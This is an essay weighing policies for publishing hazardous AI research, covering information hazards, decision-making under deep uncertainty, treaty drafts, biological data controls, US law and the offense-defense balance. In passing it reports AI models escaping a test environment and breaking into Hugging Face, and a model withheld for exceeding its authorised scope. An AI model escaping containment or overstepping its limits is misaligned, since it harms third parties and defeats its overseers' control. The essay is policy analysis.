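# Publishing dangerous AI research: choosing between strong norms, a ban and no norms under deep uncertainty

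## What the decision is about and why the odds are disputed

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes produces a result, method, dataset or piece of code that could help someone cause severe harm. A researcher with such a hazardous finding can publish it as usual, publish part of it, show it to a few people or withhold it. The laboratory that funds the work, the journal or conference that receives the paper and the government whose laws apply to them also have a say. They all need a policy in advance, because nobody can take back a finding once it has spread.

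AI research has a strong norm of openness, as Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) describe in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. The norm is visible in the backlash against a closed-access journal and in conferences that require researchers to share code and data. Doubts about it grew in the late 2010s. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether researchers should delay some findings, or never publish them, for security reasons. At the time, those who withheld AI results mostly did so to protect intellectual property.

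The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a statement of principles from 2018, contains both sides of the argument, as Whittlestone and Ovadya point out. One principle calls for AI research to be open to all, and another for restricting access where misuse endangers public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence". That condition is hard to apply because, for most hazardous findings, nobody can say whether the probability is high. It would also leave a finding unrestricted if it had a small chance of causing a catastrophe.

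### Three kinds of hazardous finding

A capability advance makes AI systems better at many tasks at once. A familiar example is GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI at first held back in 2019. Such an advance helps both translators and fraudsters, and any harm tends to come from uses that its authors never listed. Whittlestone and Ovadya say this generality makes it difficult to screen AI projects for danger at the outset, the way review boards screen medical research.

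A misuse demonstration shows that people can use existing AI systems to cause harm. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how vulnerable AI search is to people who post material to manipulate it. The paper acknowledges that manipulators could reuse its methods, but it publishes the measurements because firms already sell this kind of manipulation and defenders need the numbers to set priorities. It leaves out the templates for generating content and the tools that would have made copying easy. This case for publishing depends on the judgement that the figures help defenders more than manipulators, which is plausible where the know-how is already on sale but much less so for an attack that nobody has yet tried.

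The last kind is a hazardous discovery made by AI. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed one in December 2026, when they said that tests of unreleased models had revealed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The danger lies in the discovery itself, and a reader may not need AI to exploit it. Such a discovery could just as easily concern biology or chemistry.

The distinction matters when people borrow rules from other sciences. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which deals with research that AI systems carry out themselves, looks for precedents in the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and in the dispute over experiments with H5N1 bird flu that began in 2011. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) warns against assuming that such norms transfer. Fields differ in how hard it is to protect against harm and in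 how many people could reproduce a result, so a norm that suits biology may not suit AI. The warning applies most to capability advances. Biology's own rules can reasonably apply to a dangerous virology result, whether a person or an AI system found it.

### What a publication contains

A paper on a hazardous finding can contain up to six things, and its author can publish some and withhold the rest.

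| What the author discloses | What an attacker gains | What other readers gain |
|---|---|---|
| That the result exists | Proof that it can be done | A warning |
| The conclusion | A target, and a sense of whether the effort would pay | Grounds for setting priorities |
| The method | A route to the same result | The means to check the work and extend it |
| The code | Savings in skill and labour | Quick replication |
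| The data | Raw material, and sometimes the hazard itself | A chance to reanalyse |
| The model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A working system to run and alter without supervision | Independent testing |

Even the top row carries some danger. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that can cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a capable developer needs, and a demonstration that the bomb works encourages others to try. An attention hazard arises when someone points to dangerous material that is already public, because an attacker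 must search among a vast number of possible ways to do harm and the pointer shortens that search.

Secrecy can backfire for a similar reason. An adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide something may conclude that it is worth having. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, relays a sensible objection in its digest of writing on information hazards: people hear only about the suppressions that failed, so the famous cases are weak evidence of how often secrecy backfires. Bostrom catalogued the ways information can cause harm but did not assess how common or serious they are.

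Authors can also vary when they publish and to whom. Whittlestone and Ovadya treat content, timing and distribution as separate choices. A delay may give defenders time to prepare, which is why computer security researchers often hold a vulnerability back until a fix exists. Restricted distribution lets a few people check a result without arming everyone. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) arranges such options on a ladder of four levels:

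- full public release of code, data and evaluation methods, as far as the law allows;
- a redacted release, with the reasons on record;
- release of weights, prompts or evaluation traces to vetted outsiders who agree to terms;
- a public entry stating that a restriction exists and why, with the material to follow once the risk falls or defences are in place.

The ladder is meant to let outsiders examine the evidence for a claim without acquiring the capability behind it. It works best when the danger lies in the details, because if the idea itself is dangerous, even a public entry on the lowest rung reveals part of it.

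AI researchers share less in practice than the norm of openness suggests. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers always publish systems that others can run, and that papers often omit the models, data or source code needed to replicate the work easily. Much of this is for commercial and practical reasons. Because disclosure is already partial, restricting hazardous findings may change less than a contrast between "open" and "closed" research implies.

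### Publishing research and releasing a model

Publishing research spreads knowledge, while releasing a model lets people use a system, either through a service the developer runs or through weights that anyone can download. Developers often do one without the other. In 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Companies also routinely sell access to models while keeping their training methods secret.

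The reasons for holding back differ as well. When OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, the company's head of safety systems said that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. That concern is about how a product behaves, and a paper describing the model would raise other questions. Releasing downloadable weights involves both decisions, because weights are both a research output and a working system. A developer can monitor or shut down a service, but not copies of the weights on other people's machines.

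### Risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer that covers a hundred thousand similar houses does not know which will burn, but it knows roughly how many will, and it sets its premiums accordingly. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for situations like this, where calculation or past statistics show how outcomes are distributed across a group of cases. He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that no such group exists. A hazardous finding tends to involve uncertainty in this sense, because a result worth publishing is new.

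*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy from the research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty more broadly. Deep uncertainty exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces at work relate to one another, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. Any one of the three is enough, and disputes over publication can involve all of them. People disagree about whether describing an attack helps attackers more than defenders, and about how likely anyone is to misuse the description. Some also regard open science as a value in itself that no estimate of harm will fully offset.

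In standard decision analysis, an analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls this "predict-then-act". It works well when the probabilities have a solid basis. One can object that anyone who must act always has some probability in mind, however vague, and might as well use it. Knight granted much of this, writing that for someone facing a single case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable.

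But a publication policy has to satisfy many people at once, and on this point Lempert and colleagues have the stronger argument. They accept that one decision-maker might become confident in an estimate. When several parties with different interests must agree on a policy, however, each can be expected to choose probabilities that support the position it already favours, and there is too little evidence to rule those probabilities out. Their example is climate policy. In AI publishing, an author who wants credit for a paper and an official who would be blamed for an attack have similar reasons to choose different probabilities.

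### Three quantities nobody knows

Whittlestone and Ovadya trace much of the quarrel over openness to differing beliefs about risks, about whether restriction works, and about how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. Events have largely overtaken the last of these, now that AI systems are finding flaws in the internet's cryptography. The other two leave three quantities to estimate:

- the harm that open publication would cause;
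- the benefit that the world would lose if the author withheld the finding, including its use to defenders;
- the effectiveness of a restriction, meaning the share of the harm that it would prevent.

We can call these quantities H, B and e. If everything could be measured on one scale, withholding would be worthwhile when e × H is greater than B. The harm H is the probability p that someone misuses the finding multiplied by the damage D that would follow.

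The choice can depend on the disputed terms, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose misuse would do 1,000 units of damage, and withholding the paper would prevent half of that but lose 10 units of benefit. Withholding is then better if the probability of misuse is above 2 per cent, because 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 10. A reviewer who puts the probability at 0.2 per cent expects withholding to prevent only 1 unit of damage, and wants to publish. A colleague who puts it at 10 per cent expects withholding to prevent 50 units, and wants to withhold. Now suppose several rival groups are close to the same result, so that withholding would prevent only a twentieth of the damage. Even the colleague would then expect it to prevent only 5 units, and should publish. If secrecy draws attackers' notice, e, the share of damage prevented, can fall below zero.

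Two people can thus agree that a finding is dangerous and still want opposite policies because they disagree about e. The benefit of publishing is no easier to estimate than the harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, the central tension is that the same publication can help both those who want to misuse a technology and those who want to stop them. Withholding research also has social harms, including the concentration of control over AI in a few wealthy groups and nations, which Whittlestone and Ovadya count as a risk in its own right.

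### The missing accident record

Other fields estimate such quantities from experience. When a drug damages the liver, the damage shows up in laboratory tests, doctors record the cases, and statisticians add them up. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts this with advanced AI, whose regulators have no comparable count of harms. Some of the harms that matter may be ones that nobody has imagined yet.

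Nuclear engineers had a harder problem than drug regulators because they could not wait for a series of meltdowns. They broke a possible accident into a chain of smaller failures, estimated how often each pump or valve would fail, and combined the figures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces quantified risk assessment to this work and to the aerospace industry. It says the classical method transfers poorly to AI because it depends on engineers being able to list most of the ways a system might fail before it does. It also describes a version adapted to AI, which sorts risks into broad bands and records the assumptions behind each. The results are still judgements, but they are easier to inspect.

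One could draw a similar chain for a hazardous finding. Someone must read it, understand it, obtain what the attack requires, attempt the attack and get past the defences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) finds that chains of this kind lack historical data and that realistic tests of the steps are impractical. It adds that the steps depend on one another, a problem that better data on single steps would not solve. Suppose a tenth of would-be attackers can manage one step and a tenth can manage the next. One attacker in a hundred can manage both if the two abilities are unrelated, but one in ten can if the same skilled people have both.

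The usual substitute for data is expert estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) accepts that these may be necessary for rare and severe harms, but says their proper use and limits for advanced AI remain underexplored. Lempert and colleagues are more sceptical of expert estimates, at least those about the distant future, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised.

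A rough record of AI accidents has begun to form. CBS News listed several incidents from 2026, including a break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped their test environment. These incidents are evidence of how AI systems behave, but only indirect evidence of the effects of publishing research. Evidence of those effects will build slowly, because attackers rarely say which paper was useful, and when a laboratory withholds a finding, nobody observes the harm that publication would have done.

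## Defining the three policies precisely enough to compare

People can mean very different rules by "norm" and "ban". A legislator's ban might only put a few dozen dangerous datasets behind a login, while a laboratory director's norm might stop a whole field from describing how it trains its models. That norm would suppress far more research than the ban, even though a ban sounds stricter. Comparing the policies requires stating what each rule covers, who decides, what the exceptions are, what happens to people who break it and when it ends.

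A ban's scope alone can determine whether it is worth adopting. In the invented example from the previous section, a colleague who put the probability of misuse at 10 per cent expected that withholding one hazardous paper would prevent 50 units of damage and lose 10 units of benefit. Suppose a ban covers 20 papers a year, 6 of them hazardous, and loses 10 units of benefit for each paper covered. It prevents 300 units of damage and loses 200 units of benefit. A broader ban covers 200 papers, 9 of them hazardous, so it prevents 450 units of damage and loses 2,000 units of benefit. With the same beliefs about the danger, the colleague should support the narrow ban and oppose the broad one.

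Exceptions to a restriction preserve some of the benefit of publishing. Who decides affects which mistakes are likely, since an author has reasons to publish too much and an official has reasons to permit too little. A penalty changes how many people comply. An end date limits the harm from a mistaken restriction, which matters a lot when nobody knows the odds.

The table fixes one version of each policy.

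| | No norms | Strong norms | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | No finding is off limits | Any hazardous finding, in any field | Only a class of findings that the law defines in advance |
| Who decides | The author alone | The author first, then reviewers at the laboratory, funder, journal or conference | A government agency, with appeal to a court |
| Exceptions | Existing duties, such as contracts and official secrecy, still apply | Vetted readers can see the details, and defenders may hear early | Licensed readers can see the material |
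| Penalty | None, either for publishing or for withholding | Rejection of the paper, loss of funding or a job, a damaged reputation | Fines or prison |
| End date | None | Each restriction carries a date for release or for a fresh decision | The law lapses after three years unless legislators renew it |

Many supporters of a ban want a broader and longer one than this. The comparison uses a narrow scope and a three-year limit to give the ban a fair chance, because a law that covered research in general and never expired would do serious harm even if the danger were real.

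### The case for strong norms

The fullest set of proposed norms comes from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profit groups. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) contains six recommendations:

- Researchers should report what their work adds and why they did it, its possible consequences, and how much computing power it used.
- They should make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
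- Research leaders should review consequences early in a project, while it is still easy to change.
- Leaders should praise staff who point out possible harms.
- Peer reviewers should judge how seriously the authors have thought about consequences.
- Conferences and journals should have a separate process for deciding what to do about risky papers.

Some of the details are well chosen. Readers can use the figure for computing power to estimate what an attacker would need to copy the work. A paper reporting a small advance can cite someone else's discussion of the risks, but one reporting a breakthrough should include a fuller discussion. The separate process matters because peer reviewers are good at judging whether a paper is sound, but judging whether it is dangerous takes other expertise. Those who run it should also look for risks that the authors don't list. Otherwise an author who describes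 a danger honestly is more likely to face rejection than one who hides it.

The case for norms is that researchers understand their own work better than anyone else and can adjust norms quickly as the field changes. The coalition found no consensus among researchers about publication, but concluded that the pace of AI research required action anyway.

It also described what might go wrong. Researchers could come to treat the process as box-ticking and resent it, or play down their contribution to avoid the extra work. A discussion of misuse could give attackers ideas. People who have completed a review may feel safer than they should. The recommendations are much clearer on who should review papers than on what happens to an author who ignores the reviewers and posts the paper online. Their treatment of the penalty therefore falls short of the table's definition of strong norms.

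Whittlestone and Ovadya break the design of norms into five questions: what options there are for releasing research, when researchers should use each one, what process governs the choice, who takes part in it, and who manages and pays for all of this. The last question is easy to overlook, and a norm that nobody funds will probably depend on overworked volunteers. Whittlestone and Ovadya also want formal procedures because a laboratory will find it harder to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself if outsiders can see how it reached its decision.

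Publication can't be undone, which seems to favour secrecy. But a strict policy of caution would block a great deal of useful work because nobody can foresee every misuse, as the law professor Rebecca Crootof points out in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). She proposes that researchers agree on principles in advance, before money and ambition bias their judgement in a particular case. They would consider the size and likelihood of the harm, whether it would be permanent, whether there would be time to respond, and whether the victims would find out about it.

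Crootof's evidence that norms can spread comes from the months after OpenAI held back GPT-2. Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large version of a similar language model, partly because of OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy, a programmer, replicated the full GPT-2 and planned to release it, but held it back to help establish a norm. So one laboratory's example can change what others do within months, without any law. These cases are weaker evidence that norms prevent harm, since nobody showed that the withheld models would have caused much.

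Supporters of norms also disagree about scope. Conjecture, an AI safety company, worries mainly about findings that speed up the development of powerful AI. Safety researchers can stumble on ways to make AI more capable, so Conjecture has a written norm, the *Internal Infohazard Policy*, under which staff label each internal project according to how widely they may share it. Some safety researchers would discuss nearly every idea about AI only in private. Others reply that ideas that advance AI are rare, that researchers mostly ignore untested ones, and that fear of speaking harms safety work more than the occasional leak does. A norm like Conjecture's would cover far more ordinary research than one limited to findings that help someone carry out an attack.

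### What conferences and laboratories require

Conferences ask for disclosure more than restraint. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to write a statement on the broader impact of their work, and the next year it introduced a checklist covering research ethics and social impact. By 2025 the checklist also asked whether authors had put safeguards on data or models with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS could reject a paper without review if the checklist was missing, but authors could answer "no" to a question and explain why. This is a fairly weak norm, because it gets authors to think about the risk but leaves most of the decision to them.

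Laboratories have more power over their staff, and some use it to restrict publication. Google said in 2019 that it generally shares its research but first reviews the potential for abuse (quoted in Whittlestone and Ovadya). By 2025 the rules at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had reportedly become stricter for a reason other than abuse. Seven current and former scientists described heavier vetting and more bureaucracy to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the laboratory now publishing its work on the transformer,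 the design behind today's language models.

The reported motive was competition. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's models and work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Results like these help outsiders judge how safe a model is.

The dispute at OpenAI was over economic research, and nobody involved claimed that the findings could help an attacker. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there, according to a WIRED story excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. In his parting message, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI denied suppressing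 research and said it had expanded its economic work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

Anthropic comes closer to a norm about hazards. It treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, and weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. Difficult cases go to a formal review. The company does not explain in detail what it considers safe to publish, because it thinks doing so would itself be irresponsible. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its models, redacting details such as training methods, and aims to have independent outsiders review them. An outsider could then check some of the company's reasoning without seeing everything.

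Crootof's "pretext problem" is that an organisation can exaggerate a risk to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. She thinks a laboratory can partly address this by explaining what a system does and why it is withholding the details, so that other researchers can criticise a weak excuse. If a laboratory embargoes papers merely for being "strategic", outsiders cannot judge from that label whether the research is hazardous, so the embargo should not count as evidence that strong norms already exist.

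### The case for a ban

The most ambitious proposals for a ban aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a treaty that the United States and China would lead. MIRI has long argued that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

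Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They concede that a ban is not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but they regard superintelligence as an exception because humanity could not recover from a failure. Their argument does not depend on the exact odds, because even sceptics who think the risk is far lower might still find it unacceptable.

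Both treaties would limit the computing power that anyone can use to train an AI system. But better algorithms and chips keep reducing the computing power needed, so a limit that is safe today may not be safe in a few years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives this as the reason for restricting research as well as training. Scher and colleagues add that today's AI systems need far more data than people do to learn the same things, which suggests that much more efficient methods are still undiscovered.

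The drafts differ most in scope. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make AI more capable or more efficient, and all research into AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues restrict only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. They explicitly permit work on applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling if it does not advance general abilities. Both drafts also restrict research into better AI chips and into training spread across many small sites.

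The two drafts are otherwise similar. An international body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must forbid. Nobody could publish, teach or fund forbidden research. Each country would set up an agency to impose penalties and run a secure channel for people who made a forbidden discovery by accident. Neither draft sets the size of the penalties, but Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe and cite the fines and imprisonment in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

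In the Yudkowsky and Soares draft treaty, the head of the international agency could change the definition of restricted research immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's executive council approved it. This power lets the rule keep up with a fast-moving field, but it could also make a researcher's half-finished paper illegal without warning. The treaty has no end date, although its members would review it every three years and could withdraw with a year's notice. Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

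As policies for hazardous findings, these treaties are too broad because they forbid certain research entirely, whereas a publication ban would let a laboratory do the work and keep the result private. They are also too narrow because they target advances in AI capability. A scientist who used an existing AI system to find a way to make a virus more dangerous might break no rule in either treaty. Their enforcement plan also relies heavily on watching people. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but AI systems have since begun to make hazardous discoveries themselves.

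A proposal about biological data shows what a narrow mandatory rule could look like. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Science, 2026), Bloomfield, Black and colleagues propose limiting access to certain new data about viruses. Their main concern is data that link a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or evades the immune system. They would sort data into five levels, with tighter controls on the most dangerous, and most biological data would stay open.

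The case for controlling data rests on experiments with AI models trained on biological sequences. ESM3 did substantially worse on tasks involving viruses when its training data contained no viral proteins, and Evo 2 showed a similar drop when its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. If a dangerous ability depends on a small part of the data, a policy can restrict that part without restricting the rest of science. Scientists already work with tiered access to medical records, which is meant to protect privacy.

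Jaspreet Pannu, one of the scientists behind the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously. She also said that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some AI developers rely on their best guess when they exclude viral data. Under the proposal, governments would regularly reassess the restrictions as the science develops.

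The rule would not remove data that are already online, and anyone can use them to retrain a model whose developer left them out. Outbreaks would be a harder problem, because researchers most need to share data on a new virus quickly when those data are most dangerous. The rule would need an emergency exception that works within days. The proposal is still much closer than either treaty to the ban in the table, because it specifies a class of material, gives the reason that class matters and allows access for people who need it.

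### How far the law allows a ban

In the United States, any law against publishing research must comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means blocking publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order.

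The best-known case about a hazardous finding came eight years later. The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had put the explanation together without access to classified documents. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it ("born secret", as lawyers call it) unless officials release it.

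In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked the article. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide to a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it could eventually lead to nuclear war. He chose to avoid the worse mistake without first deciding how likely it was.

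The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, and Scher and colleagues note that it is still unsettled whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. The case is weak support for a ban on AI findings. Even with a statute about one kind of weapon to rely on, Warren issued only a temporary order. A government that wanted to stop an AI paper would probably need a statute with an equally definite subject. This is a reason to prefer something like the virus data proposal to a law covering any research that advances AI.

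Some laws already restrict publication indirectly. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can forbid patent applicants from disclosing or even using their inventions, and Scher and colleagues report hundreds of such orders on cryptography over the decades. But the rule doesn't apply to people who don't seek a patent.

Export controls reach further, since an American may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner even when both are in the same room. The law treats the conversation as an export. Until 1996 the government used its controls on military exports to hold back the private development of cryptography. When the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the licensing of encryption code, a federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that it was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government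 relaxed the rules, so this question is also unsettled.

The Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules for civilian technology, largely exempt published information and the results of basic research that researchers intend to publish. As a result, a researcher who follows a norm of sharing a method only with a few vetted colleagues may come under rules that they would have avoided by posting it publicly. Whether they need a licence depends on the technology and on who the colleagues are. A government that wanted to encourage limited release would do well to fix this before considering a ban.

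These limits apply to the US government, and other governments may have more freedom to forbid publication. A national ban also leaves an author's collaborators abroad free to publish, so both treaty drafts make each country responsible for its part of any shared project.

### The case for no norms

Scientists have practical reasons to publish. In its notes on publication norms, Partnership on AI credits openness with much of humanity's technological and cultural progress. When researchers share their work, others can catch errors, repeat the experiments and learn the field. A closed group is more likely to convince itself of something false. Openness can matter even more for dangerous research, because it lets more people look for countermeasures and gives the public a say in what happens next.

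Some also think withholding research is pointless. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that the decision was either futile or a way to create hype. Withholding a result achieves almost nothing when rivals are about to reach it too.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this idea into a general policy in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They contrast resilience, making society better able to withstand misuse, with nonproliferation, keeping powerful AI in few hands. They argue that nonproliferation requires more intrusive enforcement as capable models become cheaper to build. They also argue that it concentrates power and leaves society badly prepared once powerful AI spreads. They would put the main defences where attacks happen. Email filters and browser warnings, for example, protect people from fraudulent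 emails whatever tool the fraudster used.

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about access to AI models, but their argument also applies to papers. If attackers will learn a technique anyway, describing it publicly early gives defenders the most time to prepare. How strong this argument is depends on how quickly defenders can act. A software company can send its customers a fix for a flaw within days. Replacing a broken encryption method across the internet takes years, and a new vaccine must be tested and manufactured before it protects anyone. When defenses take that long, attackers may be able to use a published finding before defenders are ready.

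Resilience is also compatible with some norms. A government could pay for better defences while researchers agree to wait a month before publishing an attack. The argument for resilience is strongest against long or broad restrictions, which are burdensome and may persuade people that they are safe. It gives little reason to oppose a short delay that allows someone to fix a specific weakness.

A true no-norms policy would also remove openness requirements, which can now penalize researchers for caution. Partnership on AI imagines a team that withholds its training data for safety reasons and then has its paper rejected because the conference requires all authors to publish their data. Under the policy in the table, openness would be the usual practice, but nobody could enforce it, so the conference would have to accept the team's choice.

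### Where the categories blur

The line between a norm and a ban is least clear when it comes to funding. Crootof suggests that governments and charities could give research grants only to people who thoroughly assess the risks. Nobody goes to prison for breaking a grant condition, but a researcher who depends on the grant may have no practical choice but to obey it.

In biology, voluntary rules for dangerous research later gained government backing. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists agreed on voluntary guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA, which prohibited some of the most dangerous ones. The following year the US National Institutes of Health issued its own guidelines and made following them a condition of its funding. A company that took no public money could still legally ignore them.

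Funders can also push researchers to publish. Partnership on AI describes a team whose funding depends on publishing everything, but which discovers halfway through a project that some of its results are dangerous. A foundation that supports strong norms should therefore first check whether its own contracts require full publication.

Employment contracts raise a similar problem. If a laboratory forbids its staff to disclose a finding, it may be able to sue an employee who does, so a court could enforce what began as a company rule. Voluntary policies can also acquire legal weight over time. Anthropic notes that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* may serve some regulatory requirements, and Crootof observes that the law can encourage safety by making companies liable for the harm their technology causes. A judge deciding whether a company was careless might well consider whether it followed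 the norms of its field.

Even supporters of a ban expect to rely on norms. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with the publication and funding of research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and may avoid work their colleagues consider unacceptable. On this account, a ban would work more by changing what respectable scientists do than by threatening them with prison.

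In this comparison, a ban differs from strong norms in that the state punishes publication itself. A duty that someone accepted in exchange for a grant or a job is part of strong norms, even if a court would enforce the contract, while a duty that applies to everyone, including people who never agreed to it, is a ban. A ban does not necessarily produce more compliance than strong norms. Where one public agency funds nearly all the work in a field, its grant conditions may constrain researchers more than a criminal law that prosecutors seldom use.

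## Estimating the harm and the benefit of publishing

Choosing between strong norms, a ban and no norms requires at least a rough estimate of H, the harm from publishing, and B, the benefit lost by withholding. Researchers have gathered useful evidence on both, but most of it is about related questions, such as how much an AI model helps a beginner in a laboratory, so applying it to the publication of a paper takes some care.

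### How a paper helps attackers and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe give a framework for judging whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. They argue that this depends on what attackers would know anyway, whether they could use the finding, whether defenders could act on it, and how quickly a fix would spread.

Attackers who already have the knowledge gain nothing from a paper. They may have discovered it themselves or learned it from other attackers. Researchers often add that some other group would soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count this. If every group reasons that way, everyone publishes, so they want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to take. That is the right test for someone writing a norm or a law. It is less convincing for a single laboratory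 whose rivals will ignore its example. (How long the rivals would need is a separate estimate, because it affects how long a restriction works and not how dangerous the finding is.)

To use a paper, attackers must also come across it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which may be almost nothing or years of work. Even a paper about defence can help them, since a forger can learn what to avoid from the design of a system for detecting fake text.

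Publishing a finding most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what the author releases. Working code helps unskilled attackers, a new idea without code helps mainly skilled ones, and model weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

AI assistants have probably widened the zone since 2020, because they can explain a difficult paper and write the code that its authors held back. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of this ability. The institute, a British government body, expects AI agents to get better at rebuilding such tools from partial information. Withholding only the code is therefore likely to offer less protection each year.

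A paper can help defenders by giving them an insight or by warning them of a threat. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters, but it adds little when everyone already expects a single obvious misuse. The paper then has to lead to a fix, which depends on how many people work on the problem and whether a good solution exists. The fix also has to reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can change its code for every visitor at once, but a better door lock protects only the buildings where it is installed.

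Shevlane and Dafoe combine help to attackers and help to defenders into a single "security value". When choosing a policy, it is safer to count them separately, with help to attackers in H and help to defenders in B. B also includes the scientific and economic benefits that their framework leaves out. Subtracting the defensive benefit from H and also including it in B would count it twice.

### Why the answer for software flaws need not carry over

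The framework explains why computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find once the software's maker has had time to prepare. A patch is quick to write, removes the flaw completely and often installs itself. Software flaws are also plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find the same one on their own.

AI researchers borrowed this conclusion in the debate over GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile. One of them pointed out that security researchers often delay publication for only about a month, whereas OpenAI was delaying for several. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news articles, and argued that defenders need to study an attack to prepare for it.

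Many other fields have no equivalent of a software patch. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and he acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which are useful. Knowledge about nuclear weapons favors attackers even more, since the blueprint for a centrifuge that enriches uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker. In biology the balance varies by virus, since scientists can develop vaccines against some but have failed for decades to develop one against HIV.

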